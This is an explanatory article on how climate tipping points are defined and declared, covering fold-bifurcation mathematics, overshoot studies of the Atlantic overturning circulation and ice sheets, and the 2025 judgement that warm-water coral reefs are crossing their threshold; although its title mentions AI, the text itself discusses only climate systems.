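# Declaring climate tipping points crossed, from coral reefs to ice sheets, and what it would take to declare an AI point of no return

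## What a climate tipping point is and what "crossed" can mean

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, an ocean current or the world's coral reefs, reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, written by 160 researchers and published in October 2025, declared that warm-water coral reefs were already crossing theirs, at about 1.4°C of global warming. In November 2026, polar scientists at Exeter and the British Antarctic Survey warned that the ice sheets of West Antarctica and Greenland, and a North Atlantic current called the Subpolar Gyre, may have crossed theirs too (Morrison 2026, *Polar 'tipping points' warning as global warming approaches 1.5°C*). The meaning of "crossed" in such declarations depends on how the system tips.

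### How a system tips

Climate scientists call the outside pressure on a system its forcing. For a reef or an ice sheet, the forcing is mainly global warming, measured in degrees above the pre-industrial average. Much of the climate responds roughly in proportion to forcing, so a little more warming melts a little more ice. Feedbacks can make the response disproportionate. In a self-amplifying feedback (a "positive" feedback in the technical literature), a change causes more change in the same direction. A stabilising feedback pushes the system back towards where it was.

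The Greenland ice sheet has a simple feedback, which glaciologists call the melt-elevation feedback. The surface of the ice sheet rises to about three kilometres, where the air is cold. When warming melts the surface faster than snowfall rebuilds it, the surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which makes it melt faster and sink further.

A feedback of this kind does not by itself create a tipping point. Suppose each metre of lowering brings the surface into warmer air, which melts a further g metres. The total lowering is then 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1. If g is 0.5, the feedback doubles the loss and the melting then stops. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the loss continues without further warming. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a "runaway"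 condition and notes that most self-amplifying feedbacks never reach it. Arctic summer sea ice is an example. Open water absorbs more sunlight than ice does, so melting leads to more melting, but feedbacks that shed heat limit the process, and the ice has shrunk in line with cumulative emissions. The paper removed it from the list of systems with a tipping point.

When a runaway change happens, it usually ends in a second stable state. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining melt in Greenland at about 1.5°C of warming, but an ice sheet grows to cover the whole island only when warming is below roughly 0.3 to 0.5°C. Between those temperatures, Greenland can keep a large ice sheet if it already has one, though records of past climates suggest that the sheet would partly retreat. Once the ice sheet is lost, a full one would not regrow at those temperatures. This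 dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it means that recovery requires a lower forcing than the one that caused the loss. If warming rose to 1.6°C for long enough to melt the ice and then fell to 1.4°C, the full ice sheet would not grow back.

In *To tip or not to tip* (June 2026), Börner and Dijkstra studied a toy model that shows the same point exactly. It has one variable x, which could stand for an amount of ice, under a forcing F. In its simplest setting, x changes at a rate proportional to −x[(x − 2)² + F − 1], and the system rests where that expression equals zero. For F between −3 and 1, it has two stable resting points, a healthy one at x = 2 + √(1 − F) and a collapsed one at x = 0. Between them is an unstable resting point at x = 2 − √(1 − F). The system recovers if it starts above this point and collapses if it starts below.

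As F rises, the healthy state and the watershed move towards each other. At F = 1 they meet and vanish, leaving only the collapsed state. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation, and it is the textbook example of a tipping point. Lowering F to just under 1 makes the healthy state possible again, but a system that has already collapsed stays collapsed, because x = 0 remains stable until F drops below −3.

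Real systems can also tip without a bifurcation, for instance when the forcing changes too fast or a random shock, such as a marine heatwave, pushes them into a different stable state. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) treats the bifurcation as one of many mechanisms.

### A threshold or an occurrence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a tipping point in its latest full assessment as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". By this definition, a tipping point is a threshold value that exists whether or not the system has reached it. Greenland's ice sheet, for example, has one at some number of degrees of warming.

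The governance chapter of the 2025 University of Exeter report instead treats a tipping point as an event, which occurs once a system has passed a threshold and its changes are self-sustaining and hard to reverse. Such an event can be dated, at least to a decade. In this sense, Greenland has no tipping point until its ice loss becomes self-sustaining. A later chapter goes back to calling tipping points "critical thresholds", so readers cannot tell from the definitions alone whether the statement that reefs are crossing their tipping point refers to the temperature of the sea or the condition of the coral.

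Börner and Dijkstra see the shift from threshold to occurrence across the field, and they object that it confuses how stable a system is with what the system is currently doing. The objection is a good one for judging a declaration, because the IPCC's wording separates the threshold from the change that follows it, and the two need separate evidence.

The definitions also differ over speed and permanence. Some require that the system stay changed even after the pressure on it eases. The IPCC does not, because, as Armstrong McKay and colleagues explain, the limits of climate models make irreversibility hard to prove over long periods. Their own definition doesn't require abrupt change either, only that the system itself set the pace of the transition. They estimate that the Greenland ice sheet would take about 10,000 years to disappear, or a minimum of about 1,000 if warming went far beyond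 the threshold.

### From neighbourhoods to ice sheets

The phrase "tipping point" came to climate science from the study of cities. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), who prefer more specific terms in climate science, trace it to Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling's work on racial segregation in the United States. In that work, a mostly white neighbourhood "tipped" once its non-white population reached a certain share, after which white residents left until the neighbourhood was mostly Black. Researchers have since disputed the model even for segregation. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* popularised the idea in 2000, with examples from public health and policing.

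The climate scientist James Hansen took up the term "tipping point" in a 2005 lecture to the American Geophysical Union, warning of feedbacks that could suddenly speed up climate change. Two years later, Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber argued in a commentary that climate policy had to tip the economy away from carbon to avoid tipping the climate. The term had a political purpose from the start and appeared in lectures and editorials before it had a technical definition.

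The underlying science was older. Researchers had been working on what they called abrupt climate change since the 1970s, and *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) credits Wallace Broecker with a pioneering role. He proposed that the climate could reorganise rapidly, especially through disturbances to the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries heat northward. The mathematics of folds had also been popular earlier, as René Thom's "catastrophe theory", which enthusiasts in the 1970s applied to subjects as different as economics and linguistics. The theory fell out of favour when critics found little evidence behind many of the applications.

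In 2008, Lenton and colleagues formally defined a tipping point as the value of a control parameter, such as global temperature, at which a tiny further push changes the state of the system significantly within a given time. Anyone who applies this definition has to decide what counts as significant and how long to wait. They also named nine "tipping elements", parts of the Earth system at least about 1,000 kilometres across that human activity could tip, including the Greenland ice sheet, the AMOC and the Amazon rainforest.

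The 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues redid this work with fourteen more years of evidence from past climates, observations and models. They extended the waiting time from about 1,000 years to about 10,000, long enough to include the slow loss of an ice sheet. Their list has nine elements that matter to how the whole planet works and seven that matter regionally. They gave a best estimate and a range for each element's threshold. Three elements from the frozen regions show how much these estimates vary.

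| System | Threshold: best estimate (range) | Time the change would take | Confidence in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8 to 3°C) | 10,000 years (1,000 to 15,000) | High |
| Barents Sea winter ice | 1.6°C (1.5 to 1.7°C) | 25 years | Low |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3°C (4.5 to 8.7°C) | 20 years (10 to 100) | High |

A narrow range does not mean the threshold is well known. The range for the Barents Sea rests on two climate models that happened to agree. Greenland's range is wider and draws on more studies, but their results conflict. Three modelling studies put the threshold near 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7°C. A fourth, which coupled the ice to the atmosphere, found no threshold for collapse, but found that some of the loss became irreversible at around 2 to 2.5°C. The review's range for the AMOC is 1.4 to 8.0°C, which is too wide to constrain the threshold much.

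Warming was about 1.1°C when the review appeared, already within the lower end of the estimated temperature ranges for five tipping points. The review rated six tipping points as likely between 1.5°C and just under 2°C, including those for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and low-latitude coral reefs.

Estimates of tipping points also change. By 2025 Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, a summary of the Exeter report, listed the AMOC among the systems that likely have a tipping point around 2°C. A revision like that can put the best estimate of a threshold below the current level of warming, even if temperatures haven't risen.

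### Four senses of "crossed"

A scientist who says a system has crossed its tipping point may be making any of four claims, which range from a comparison of two published numbers to a forecast that includes what people will do.

| Sense | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate exceeded | Warming has passed the best estimate of the threshold | A temperature record and a published estimate |
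| Threshold exceeded | Warming has passed the true threshold, wherever it lies | Warming above the whole credible range, or separate evidence that pins the threshold down |
| Change under way | A self-amplifying transition has begun | Observations of the system changing out of proportion to the forcing, and a feedback that explains the excess |
| Loss committed | The loss will follow even if the forcing stops growing, or falls as far as people could realistically bring it down | Projections of the system under halted and under realistically falling forcing, from models that reproduce its past behaviour |

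Greenland can illustrate all four senses. If warming reaches 1.6°C, it has passed the 2022 review's best estimate of 1.5°C, so the first sense holds. But if the true threshold is 2.7°C, the other three don't. The ice sheet is shrinking, but it would settle at a somewhat smaller size if warming stopped there. Passing the best estimate still matters, because if 1.5°C is the middle of what the evidence supports, there is about an even chance that warming has passed the true threshold, and that chance rises with each further tenth of a degree. The October 2025 statement on reefs starts from a similar comparison, between a central estimate of 1.2°C and warming of about 1.4°C.

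Now suppose the true threshold is 1.5°C. At 1.6°C, the world has crossed it, but an ice sheet kilometres thick responds slowly. For the first decades, it loses ice mostly because the air has warmed and very little because its surface has sunk, so the self-amplifying change has not yet taken hold. Someone who looked only at the ice would have trouble telling this case from the previous one.

If warming stays at 1.6°C for some centuries, the ice sheet's sinking surface becomes the main cause of further melting. The change is then under way, but the loss is not necessarily committed, because people might bring temperatures down far enough and soon enough for snowfall to rebuild what remains. The Exeter report allows for this in a table that describes a system as committed to irreversible change only after it has been past its tipping point "for a certain amount of time". Global Tipping Points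 adds that slow systems can tolerate a temporary overshoot, a period of forcing above the threshold, better than fast ones.

Warming can also pass the true threshold before it reaches the best estimate. The 2025 Exeter report put warming at 1.4°C, which is above the lower end of the 2022 range for Greenland, 0.8°C, but below the best estimate. If the true threshold is 0.8°C, warming passed it years ago. The word "may" in a declaration often refers to this possibility.

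Unlike the other three, the fourth sense includes a judgement about human action. Morrison describes crossing an ice-sheet tipping point as the start of a process that "continues even if warming stops". This description leaves open whether the ice would still be lost if temperatures came back down, and the polar scientists behind the November 2026 warning are asking governments to bring them down.

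## Why passing a threshold and losing the system are different events

When the forcing on a system passes a threshold, the system's healthy equilibrium disappears, but the ice, water or coral takes time to respond. If the forcing falls soon enough, the system may not collapse at all. A system can also collapse while the forcing is below the threshold.

### The length of the delay

Close to a fold, systems as different as an ice sheet and an ocean current follow the same equation after a change of units:

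dx/dt = r + x²

Here x measures how far the system has moved towards collapse, and r is how far the forcing exceeds the threshold. When r is negative, the system has a stable resting point at x = −√(−r) and an unstable one, the watershed, at x = +√(−r). The two meet at r = 0. When r is positive, the system has no resting point and x grows without limit, which represents collapse.

For a constant positive r, the solution is x = √r · tan(√r · t). It goes from minus infinity to plus infinity as √r · t goes from −π/2 to π/2, so the whole passage takes π/√r units of time. The delay is therefore longer when the forcing exceeds the threshold by less. The passage takes about 31 units for r = 0.01 and 16 for r = 0.04, or about 310 and 160 years if a unit is ten years.

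Very little seems to happen for most of that time. With r = 0.01, x takes 29 of the 31 units to get from −1 to 1, and it spends half of the whole passage between −0.1 and 0.1. Its speed is only 0.01 at zero and about a hundred times greater at 1, after which the rest of the collapse takes a single unit, or ten years. Because x slows down until it reaches zero, halfway through the passage, an observer would see the change losing speed for roughly the first 150 years, much as if the system were settling into a new balance.

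The unit of time depends on the system. At the same r, a system with a unit of one year would collapse in about 31 years, and one with a unit of a century would collapse in about 3,100 years.

The forcing usually keeps rising during the delay. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary systems that both have a threshold of 2°C. Warming rises steadily and passes 2°C in year 50. The fast system tips almost at once. The slow one begins to tip only after warming has exceeded 2.5°C, and it doesn't tip fully until about year 100. Someone who inferred the threshold from the slow system's collapse would put it half a degree too high.

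The delay can also be unpredictable. Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, studied the AMOC in a simplified climate model with about 100,000 variables. At a carbon dioxide (CO₂) concentration of 360 parts per million (ppm), the 1995 level, the model's AMOC had one strong stable state and one weak one. At 460 ppm, the strong state was no longer stable, but a remnant of it, called a ghost state, could still hold the circulation for a long time. In 11 runs at a constant 460 ppm from similar starting points, some collapsed after 400 to 500 years and others after more than 6,000, while two had not collapsed after 7,000 years. Some collapses were abrupt, without apparent warning. At 500 and 540 ppm, the strong state broke down quickly, as expected from the formula for a larger r. Nobody knows whether the real AMOC has a threshold of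 this kind, and the model's simple treatment of sea ice and sinking water may exaggerate the circulation's swings.

### Returning in time

If the forcing falls back below the threshold during the delay, the healthy resting point and the watershed reappear. The system recovers if it has not yet passed the watershed. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (Enache, Kozak and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution for the simplest case, in which the forcing jumps above the threshold, stays constant for a while and then drops.

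Suppose r starts at −1, so the system rests at x = −1, and r then jumps to 0.01. The deadline for saving the system depends on how far the forcing eventually drops.

| Forcing after the drop | Position of the watershed | Latest drop that saves the system |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.01 | None | None: collapse follows |
| Just below 0 | Just above 0 | 15 units (about 150 years) |
| −0.01 | 0.1 | 23 units (about 230 years) |
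| −1 | 1 | 29 units (about 290 years) |

With r = 0.04 during the overshoot, the last of these deadlines shrinks from about 290 years to about 140.

Real warming would rise and fall gradually. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived the limit for a forcing that follows a parabola around its peak. The system avoids tipping if

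d · R · t² ≤ 16,

where R is the peak excess over the threshold, t is the time spent above it, and d measures how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances near the threshold. In the simple equation d is 4, so t can be at most 2/√R. That allows 20 units for a peak excess of 0.01 and 10 units for 0.04. These limits are tighter than those for a sudden jump and drop, because a gradual forcing has already pushed the system close to x = 0 when the overshoot begins, and the watershed is still close by when it ends.

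The three mathematicians checked their law against a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which moist winds from the ocean bring rain, the rain releases heat over the land, and the heat strengthens the winds. The forcing is the share of sunlight that the region reflects, which haze can increase. That share is now about 0.47, and the modelled monsoon eventually shuts down if it stays above 0.53. The monsoon survived an overshoot of 0.005 that lasted about 30 years, but it could survive one four times as large for only about 15. The model is too simple for these figures to guide policy, but they follow the law closely.

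The inverse-square law assumes a small overshoot. Enache and colleagues found that it overestimates the safe time when the peak excess above the threshold is larger than the margin, the distance below the threshold to which the forcing returns. For such overshoots, doubling the excess roughly halves the safe time, while the law predicts a drop of only about 30%. With a margin of 1 and a constant excess of 5, the exact limit is 0.38 units of time, but the law gives 0.89. Overshoots like this are plausible for the climate. If a system's threshold is 1.6°C and warming peaks at 2°C before returning to 1.5°C, the excess is four times the margin.

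Ritchie and colleagues (2021) applied the theory to simple models of four climate systems, using thresholds from earlier studies. For the AMOC, they assumed a threshold of 4°C and tried two overshoots. In the first, warming peaked at 5°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The flow fell from 9 to 2 million cubic metres per second and did not recover. In the second, warming peaked higher, at 6°C, but settled within 1,150 years. The flow weakened severely and then recovered.

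They also compared an ice cap, which responds slowly and has a threshold of 2°C, with the Amazon forest, which responds fast and has a higher threshold. A peak of 3.5°C that settled at 1.5°C after 350 years destroyed the ice cap but not the forest. A peak of 5°C that settled after 120 years destroyed the forest but not the ice cap. Fast systems therefore limit how high warming can safely peak, and slow systems limit the level at which it can safely settle.

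*Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) applied this reasoning to the thresholds and timescales in the 2022 review by Armstrong McKay and colleagues. If warming settled at 2°C, four to seven of the review's tipping elements would most likely tip. If it peaked at 2°C but stayed above 1.5°C for only 100 years, two to four would. For a peak of 3°C, the same 100-year limit would reduce the number from between eight and eleven to about four.

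Fast systems could survive only a small overshoot lasting a few decades, and coral reefs and the Subpolar Gyre could tolerate the least. All the elements might avoid tipping if warming stayed above 1.5°C for less than 30 years and peaked below 2.5°C. The slowest elements would be committed to tipping only after an overshoot lasting nearly 1,000 years, and Greenland's ice sheet could withstand one lasting more than 10,000 years. The Greenland figure depends heavily on the review's own estimate that the ice sheet would take about 10,000 years to disappear, though simulations with two detailed ice-sheet models agree with it.

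The calculation is probably optimistic in treating each system separately, since the collapse of one could push another towards its threshold. It also assumes that every system tips through a fold. A larger problem is that every safe overshoot requires temperatures to come down, and the calculation does not consider how fast people could remove carbon dioxide from the air. Peter Cox, who co-wrote both the 2021 and the 2025 papers, said in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that slowing and reversing warming always has value because overshoot need not lead to permanent change. In the same article, Steven Lade, who studies the resilience of ecosystems and societies, worried that people would take the result as permission to wait a century. The mathematics supports Cox's conclusion but not waiting, because each further rise in peak warming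 shortens the time available to return below the threshold.

### Tipping below the threshold

A system can also collapse because the forcing changes too fast, even if it never passes the threshold. Börner and Dijkstra's toy model, in which a low x means collapse, has a second setting that shows how. In this setting, a rise in the forcing F moves both the healthy resting point and the watershed upwards:

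- healthy state: x = 5 + 3(F − 1) + √(1 − F)
- watershed: x = 5 + 3(F − 1) − √(1 − F)

At F = 0, the healthy state is at 3 and the watershed is at 1. At F = 0.7, they are at about 4.65 and 3.55. The fold is at F = 1, so a healthy state exists the whole time. If F rises slowly, the system follows the healthy state from 3 to 4.65. But if F rises too fast, the system is still near 3 when the watershed reaches 3.55, which puts it on the wrong side, and it collapses. In Börner and Dijkstra's runs, the system survived when the rise took 200 units of time and collapsed when it took 143.

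They found the same dependence on speed in runs of the Community Earth System Model, a comprehensive climate model. The model's AMOC collapsed when CO₂ rose by 2.5 ppm a year, close to the current pace, but not when it rose by 0.5 ppm a year. A very slow rise could strengthen the circulation. The result also depended on how much fresh water entered the ocean surface. Under the same intermediate-emissions scenario, the AMOC recovered with one constant freshwater input and collapsed with a higher one. A warming threshold for the AMOC therefore holds only for a given freshwater input and a given pace of change.

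Random variability can also tip a system. Weather constantly disturbs ice and oceans, and a run of disturbances in the same direction can push a system past the watershed even if the forcing stays constant. This is more likely near the threshold, where the watershed is closer to the system's current state. When Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber added random disturbances to their equation, the boundary between safe and unsafe overshoots became a gradual change in the probability of tipping, and some systems tipped even though the forcing had never reached the threshold.

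Cini, Zappa and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-shaped hysteresis cycles of the AMOC under increasing CO2 forcing*, tested how much this matters in the same simplified climate model that Börner and colleagues used. In three runs, they raised CO₂ from 354 to 954 ppm over 3,000 years, about a tenth of the current pace, and then lowered it at the same rate. Two runs began from the same state except for a tiny random change in air pressure, and the third began from a state eight years earlier. The AMOC collapsed in all three, but at CO₂ levels ranging from 550 to 700 ppm, so the earliest and latest collapses were more than 750 years apart. The recovery levels varied even more, by up to 300 ppm. In one run, the AMOC recovered at a higher CO₂ level than the one at which it had collapsed, the reverse of ordinary hysteresis.

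The ghost state may account for part of the spread. If the strong AMOC had already lost its stability at 460 ppm, as it had in Börner and colleagues' experiments, it lasted 450 to 1,200 years beyond its threshold in these runs. The comparison is rough, because the AMOC started at different strengths in the two teams' versions of the model. But it suggests that even a very slow experiment can miss a threshold by a wide margin. Cini and colleagues concluded that defining a single critical level of CO₂ for the AMOC might be impossible.

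### One scenario, two outcomes

The same kind of split appeared in a more detailed model under a realistic scenario. In *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G*, Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2022) ran a NASA climate model ten times under a standard intermediate-emissions scenario. The runs differed only in their initial conditions. After 400 years, the AMOC was strong in eight runs and had shut down in two.

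The researchers traced the split to random differences in how sea ice moved and melted in the Irminger Sea, near Greenland, after the growth in greenhouse gases slowed at the end of the 21st century. Unlike many earlier experiments, theirs added no fresh water from outside to force a collapse. They believed no model of this class had shown such a split before.

The two shutdowns may not have been permanent. Börner and colleagues looked at three of the ten runs in detail. The AMOC weakened in all three, then began to recover around 2100 in one and after 2200 in another. In the third it was still weak in 2500 but eventually recovered. The NASA runs are therefore strong evidence that identical emissions can lead to very different outcomes over a century, but weaker evidence that chance can decide whether the AMOC is lost for good.

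Börner and colleagues ran three scenarios ten times each in their own model. The AMOC stayed strong in every run under low emissions and collapsed in every run under higher emissions. In the intermediate scenario, CO₂ stayed above 460 ppm after 2050, so the strong state had lost its stability, but the ghost state held some runs for centuries while others collapsed. When the team plotted both models' salinity patterns, the three NASA runs diverged in a similar way, which suggests that the same mechanism could be at work in both. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the NASA model's stability is unknown.

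Thresholds still matter in these experiments, since the level of emissions determined the outcome in two of the three scenarios. But in the range of forcing between those two, no single number separates survival from collapse, at least on the timescales that matter to people. For a system in that range, the probability of collapse by a given date is more informative. Cini, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) estimate such probabilities for a very high emissions scenario in *Assessing the probability of CO₂-driven AMOC transitions using a rare event algorithm*. In their simplified model, an AMOC collapse is exceptionally unlikely this century, but its probability reaches 20% by 2150 and 95% by 2200. The model leaves out meltwater from Greenland, so the true probabilities could be higher.

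### Consequences for the four senses of "crossed"

A claim that warming has exceeded the best estimate of a threshold is only as reliable as the estimate, which can be too high because a system may collapse some time after warming passes the true threshold. Some published thresholds may come from simulations in which warming was still rising when the system collapsed. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox acknowledge this possible weakness in their own inputs. Where it applies, the true threshold is lower than the published one, and warming may pass the true threshold before reaching the estimate.

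Even if warming has certainly exceeded the true threshold, the system may not be lost. In the 2021 model, the AMOC spent centuries beyond its threshold and recovered. A system can also tip while warming is still below the threshold, if warming has risen fast or if the system is close enough to the threshold for random variability to tip it.

In the equation dx/dt = r + x², change becomes self-amplifying only when x passes zero. In the example with a unit of ten years, that happens about 150 years after the forcing jumps above the threshold. For nearly 150 years after that, a large enough drop in the forcing can still save the system. So even if scientists could observe self-amplifying change in time, they would not have shown that the loss was committed. Börner and Dijkstra hold that tipping can be confirmed only in retrospect.

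Whether a loss is committed depends on future forcing, so scientists who declare one committed have to specify how much cooling they consider realistic, and how soon. Even a true declaration can leave the timing almost entirely open, as Börner and colleagues' runs at a constant 460 ppm show.

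## The 2025 judgement on warm-water coral reefs

The declaration on coral reefs is the most definite of the recent statements about climate tipping points. The Exeter scientists wrote in the key messages from Global Tipping Points that reefs "are crossing their thermal tipping point", without the "may" they used for the polar ice sheets. They based this judgement on a temperature record, an estimated threshold and observations of a bleaching event that began in 2023.

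### How heat kills coral

Microscopic algae live in corals' tissue and give them their colour and most of their food. When the water gets slightly warmer than the summer maximum the corals are used to, the combination of heat and strong light makes them expel the algae. The corals' white skeletons then show through, which is why biologists call the process bleaching. A bleached coral is still alive and can take up algae again if the water cools soon enough, but otherwise it starves.

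The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) uses satellites to track the risk of coral bleaching in degree heating weeks, a measure that combines how hot the water gets with how long the heat lasts. Water that stays 2°C above the local summer maximum for four weeks accumulates 8 degree heating weeks. According to the magazine Down To Earth, a score of 4 or more is associated with significant bleaching, and at 8 or more, widespread bleaching and death can occur.

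The score measures heat in the water, not its effect on the coral, and the same heat may do less damage to a reef that has already lost its most sensitive corals. Pearce-Kelly, Altieri and colleagues (2025) note in *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points* that the scale may need adjusting for this reason.

Corals die in local heatwaves, so a global warming threshold measures the danger to them only indirectly. Warming raises the temperature from which each heatwave starts. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the sea surface over reefs warmed by 0.81°C between 1985 and 2025. A global threshold for reefs is best understood as the level of warming at which damaging heatwaves come too often for coral to recover between them.

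### How the threshold came down to 1.2°C

In a 2018 special report, the IPCC projected that warm-water reefs would face a very high risk at 1.2°C. It found that most of the available evidence suggested coral-dominated ecosystems would no longer exist at or above that temperature. In a 2022 review, Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold higher, at 1.5°C, with a range of 1 to 2°C. In the first Global Tipping Points Report, in 2023, Lenton and colleagues lowered the best estimate to 1.2°C and the top of the range to 1.5°C. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues endorsed these figures in February 2025, and the Exeter report used them in October.

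Pearce-Kelly and colleagues cite the following findings.

| Global warming | Finding |
|---|---|
| 0.7°C | Large-scale bleaching became apparent in the 1990s (IPCC, 2022) |
| 1.2°C | Very high risk, with coral-dominated ecosystems mostly gone (IPCC, 2018) |
| 1.5°C | Irreversible shifts above this level (IPCC, 2022); loss of 70 to 90% of coral in several assessments and 95 to 99% in finer-scale models |
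| 2.0°C | Loss of 99% of coral, or all of it in finer-scale models |

The central estimate of 1.2°C and the top of the range are expert judgements, and the central estimate was not calculated from these findings. The article is a perspective, a format in which scientists argue for a view, and its eleven authors used no data sets. The central estimate matches the IPCC's 2018 projection, and the top of the range matches the level above which the IPCC expected irreversible shifts.

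The bottom of the range, 1.0°C, has weaker support. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues base it on the finding that four to six weeks of water 1°C above the local summer maximum can cause mass bleaching. That finding is about local heatwaves, which can happen at many levels of global warming, so it cannot establish a global threshold of 1.0°C.

Pearce-Kelly and colleagues spend much of the article arguing that the true threshold may be even lower, because most assessments consider heat alone. Bleached corals catch diseases more easily and build weaker skeletons, which storms break. Polluted water and overfishing slow their recovery. The researchers expect a fuller assessment of these interactions to give a lower threshold in most cases, but they acknowledge that nobody has done one yet.

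They also recommend that scientists take a precautionary approach where knowledge is lacking, by favouring values from the lower part of the range. This makes more sense for a safety limit, where erring low does less harm than erring high, than for a declaration, where a lower threshold lets scientists announce the crossing sooner whether or not reefs have actually changed. If caution helped lower the estimate to 1.2°C, passing that temperature is weaker evidence that reefs have tipped.

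### The chance that warming has passed the threshold

Three of the reef specialists behind the Exeter report, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), explain the reasoning most clearly in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*. They say reefs have breached their tipping point, and put current warming at about 1.35°C, above the central estimate of 1.2°C for that threshold. They add that warming in 2024 exceeded 1.5°C, the top of the estimated range, and that long-term warming will reach that level within a decade.

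Long-term warming has not yet reached 1.5°C. A single year above that level is not enough, and scientists expect the long-term crossing within a decade. The "yes" therefore depends mainly on comparing 1.35°C with 1.2°C.

An invented probability distribution can illustrate how much that comparison supports. Suppose the true threshold is certain to lie between 1.0 and 1.5°C, and that its probability rises in a straight line to a peak at 1.2°C and then falls in a straight line to zero. At the peak, the chance that warming has passed the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. For a higher level of warming x, it is

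1 − (1.5 − x)² / (0.5 × 0.3).

The table compares the result with the same kind of distribution for the 2022 review's estimate, which peaks at 1.5°C and ranges from 1 to 2°C.

| Warming | Chance of having passed the threshold, 2023 estimate | Same, 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | 40% | 8% |
| 1.35°C | 85% | 25% |
| 1.4°C | 93% | 32% |
| 1.5°C | 100% | 50% |

The first three temperatures in the table all appeared in 2025 as figures for current warming: 1.2°C in the article by Pearce-Kelly and colleagues, about 1.35°C in the Q&A, and 1.4°C in the Exeter report. Depending on which figure is used, the chance that reefs had crossed their threshold ranges from less than even to more than nine in ten. The choice of threshold estimate matters even more. With warming at 1.4°C, reefs had probably not crossed their threshold if the 2022 review's estimate is right, but very probably had if the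 2023 revision is.

The calculation also helps explain why Global Tipping Points gives a probability above 99% that reefs will tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5°C. The report takes 1.5°C as the upper end of the threshold's range, so the probability is only as reliable as that estimate. The 2022 review put the upper end at 2°C.

Warming has certainly exceeded the current best estimate of the threshold, which is one of the four senses of "crossed". If the 2023 range is right, it has probably exceeded the true threshold too. Comparing temperatures cannot establish the other two senses, that a self-amplifying change is under way and that the loss is committed.

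### Exposure and death in the fourth bleaching event

The fourth global bleaching event lasted from early 2023 to mid-2025. According to NOAA's *World's Fourth Mass Coral Bleaching Event Likely Ended in 2025* (2026), heat high enough to cause bleaching reached 84% of the world's reef area, and observers documented mass bleaching in at least 83 countries and territories. The third event, from 2014 to 2017, hit about two-thirds of reefs (Africanews, 2025).

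The 84% of reefs often described as "affected" by the event did not all bleach, let alone die. NOAA notes that some reefs stayed healthy in very warm water. In 2024, the hottest year of the event, 42.6% of reefs reached 8 degree heating weeks, the level at which widespread coral death becomes a risk.

The best global measure of the damage is hard coral cover, the share of the reef surface that living hard corals occupy. GCRMN estimated from 87,299 surveys at 36,886 sites that cover fell by 8.9% between 2023 and 2024 (credible interval 6.4 to 11.3%), from about 28.3% of the reef surface to 25.8%. This was the largest single-year decline on record. Cover is a net figure, so growth on some reefs offsets some of the deaths on others. It also reflects losses unrelated to heat, such as those from storms and coral-eating starfish.

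GCRMN's summary for policymakers, *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026), reports coral losses of 6.5%, 9.9%, 6.6% and, so far, 8.9% in the four global bleaching events. The fourth event was the most intense, but the measured loss was larger in the second, in 2010. The final loss from the fourth will probably be higher than 8.9%, because the data end in 2024 and 27.4% of reefs reached 8 degree-heating weeks again in 2025.

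Some places lost far more coral than the global average. Down To Earth, citing the full GCRMN report, says that more than 90% of the branching *Acropora* corals and their close relatives died in Belize. Coral cover on 33 reefs in the US Virgin Islands fell by 47%. In the Dominican Republic, about 70% of reefs ended up with less than 5% coral cover. On the southern Great Barrier Reef, GCRMN (2025) recorded a fall of 30.6% in a year, to below the long-term average. The central part of the reef lost 13.9%, but its cover of 28.6% was still above the long-term average of 19.8%.

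These figures provide a rough test of the IPCC's 2018 projection. Warming has passed 1.2°C, yet reefs in most regions still have substantial coral. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues consider a reef collapsed when its coral cover is too low to support the usual range of life, typically at about 10%, and has not recovered for a decade. In 2024 the Caribbean average was 7.1%, but the global average was more than twice the collapse level. Either the projection was too pessimistic or the damage lags behind the warming. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the ocean takes roughly 25 to 50 years to undergo most of the warming that a given level of greenhouse gases will eventually cause.

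Their best example of a self-amplifying change is the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, which lost 90% of its coral cover after heatwaves in 2015 and 2016. So few adult corals survived that observers saw no new growth for three years. The survivors produced fewer larvae, which also had fewer places to settle because the dead skeletons crumbled into rubble and sediment, where larvae settle poorly, and a coral-eroding sponge spread over some of the remaining rock.

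The global data give less support to such a feedback. Seaweed often takes over when a reef fails to recover, and its cover has grown by 44% since the 1980–2009 period. But its cover is still only 6.8%, which GCRMN does not regard as a sign of irreversible change. After the third bleaching event, coral cover rose by 6% in two years, restoring most of what had been lost.

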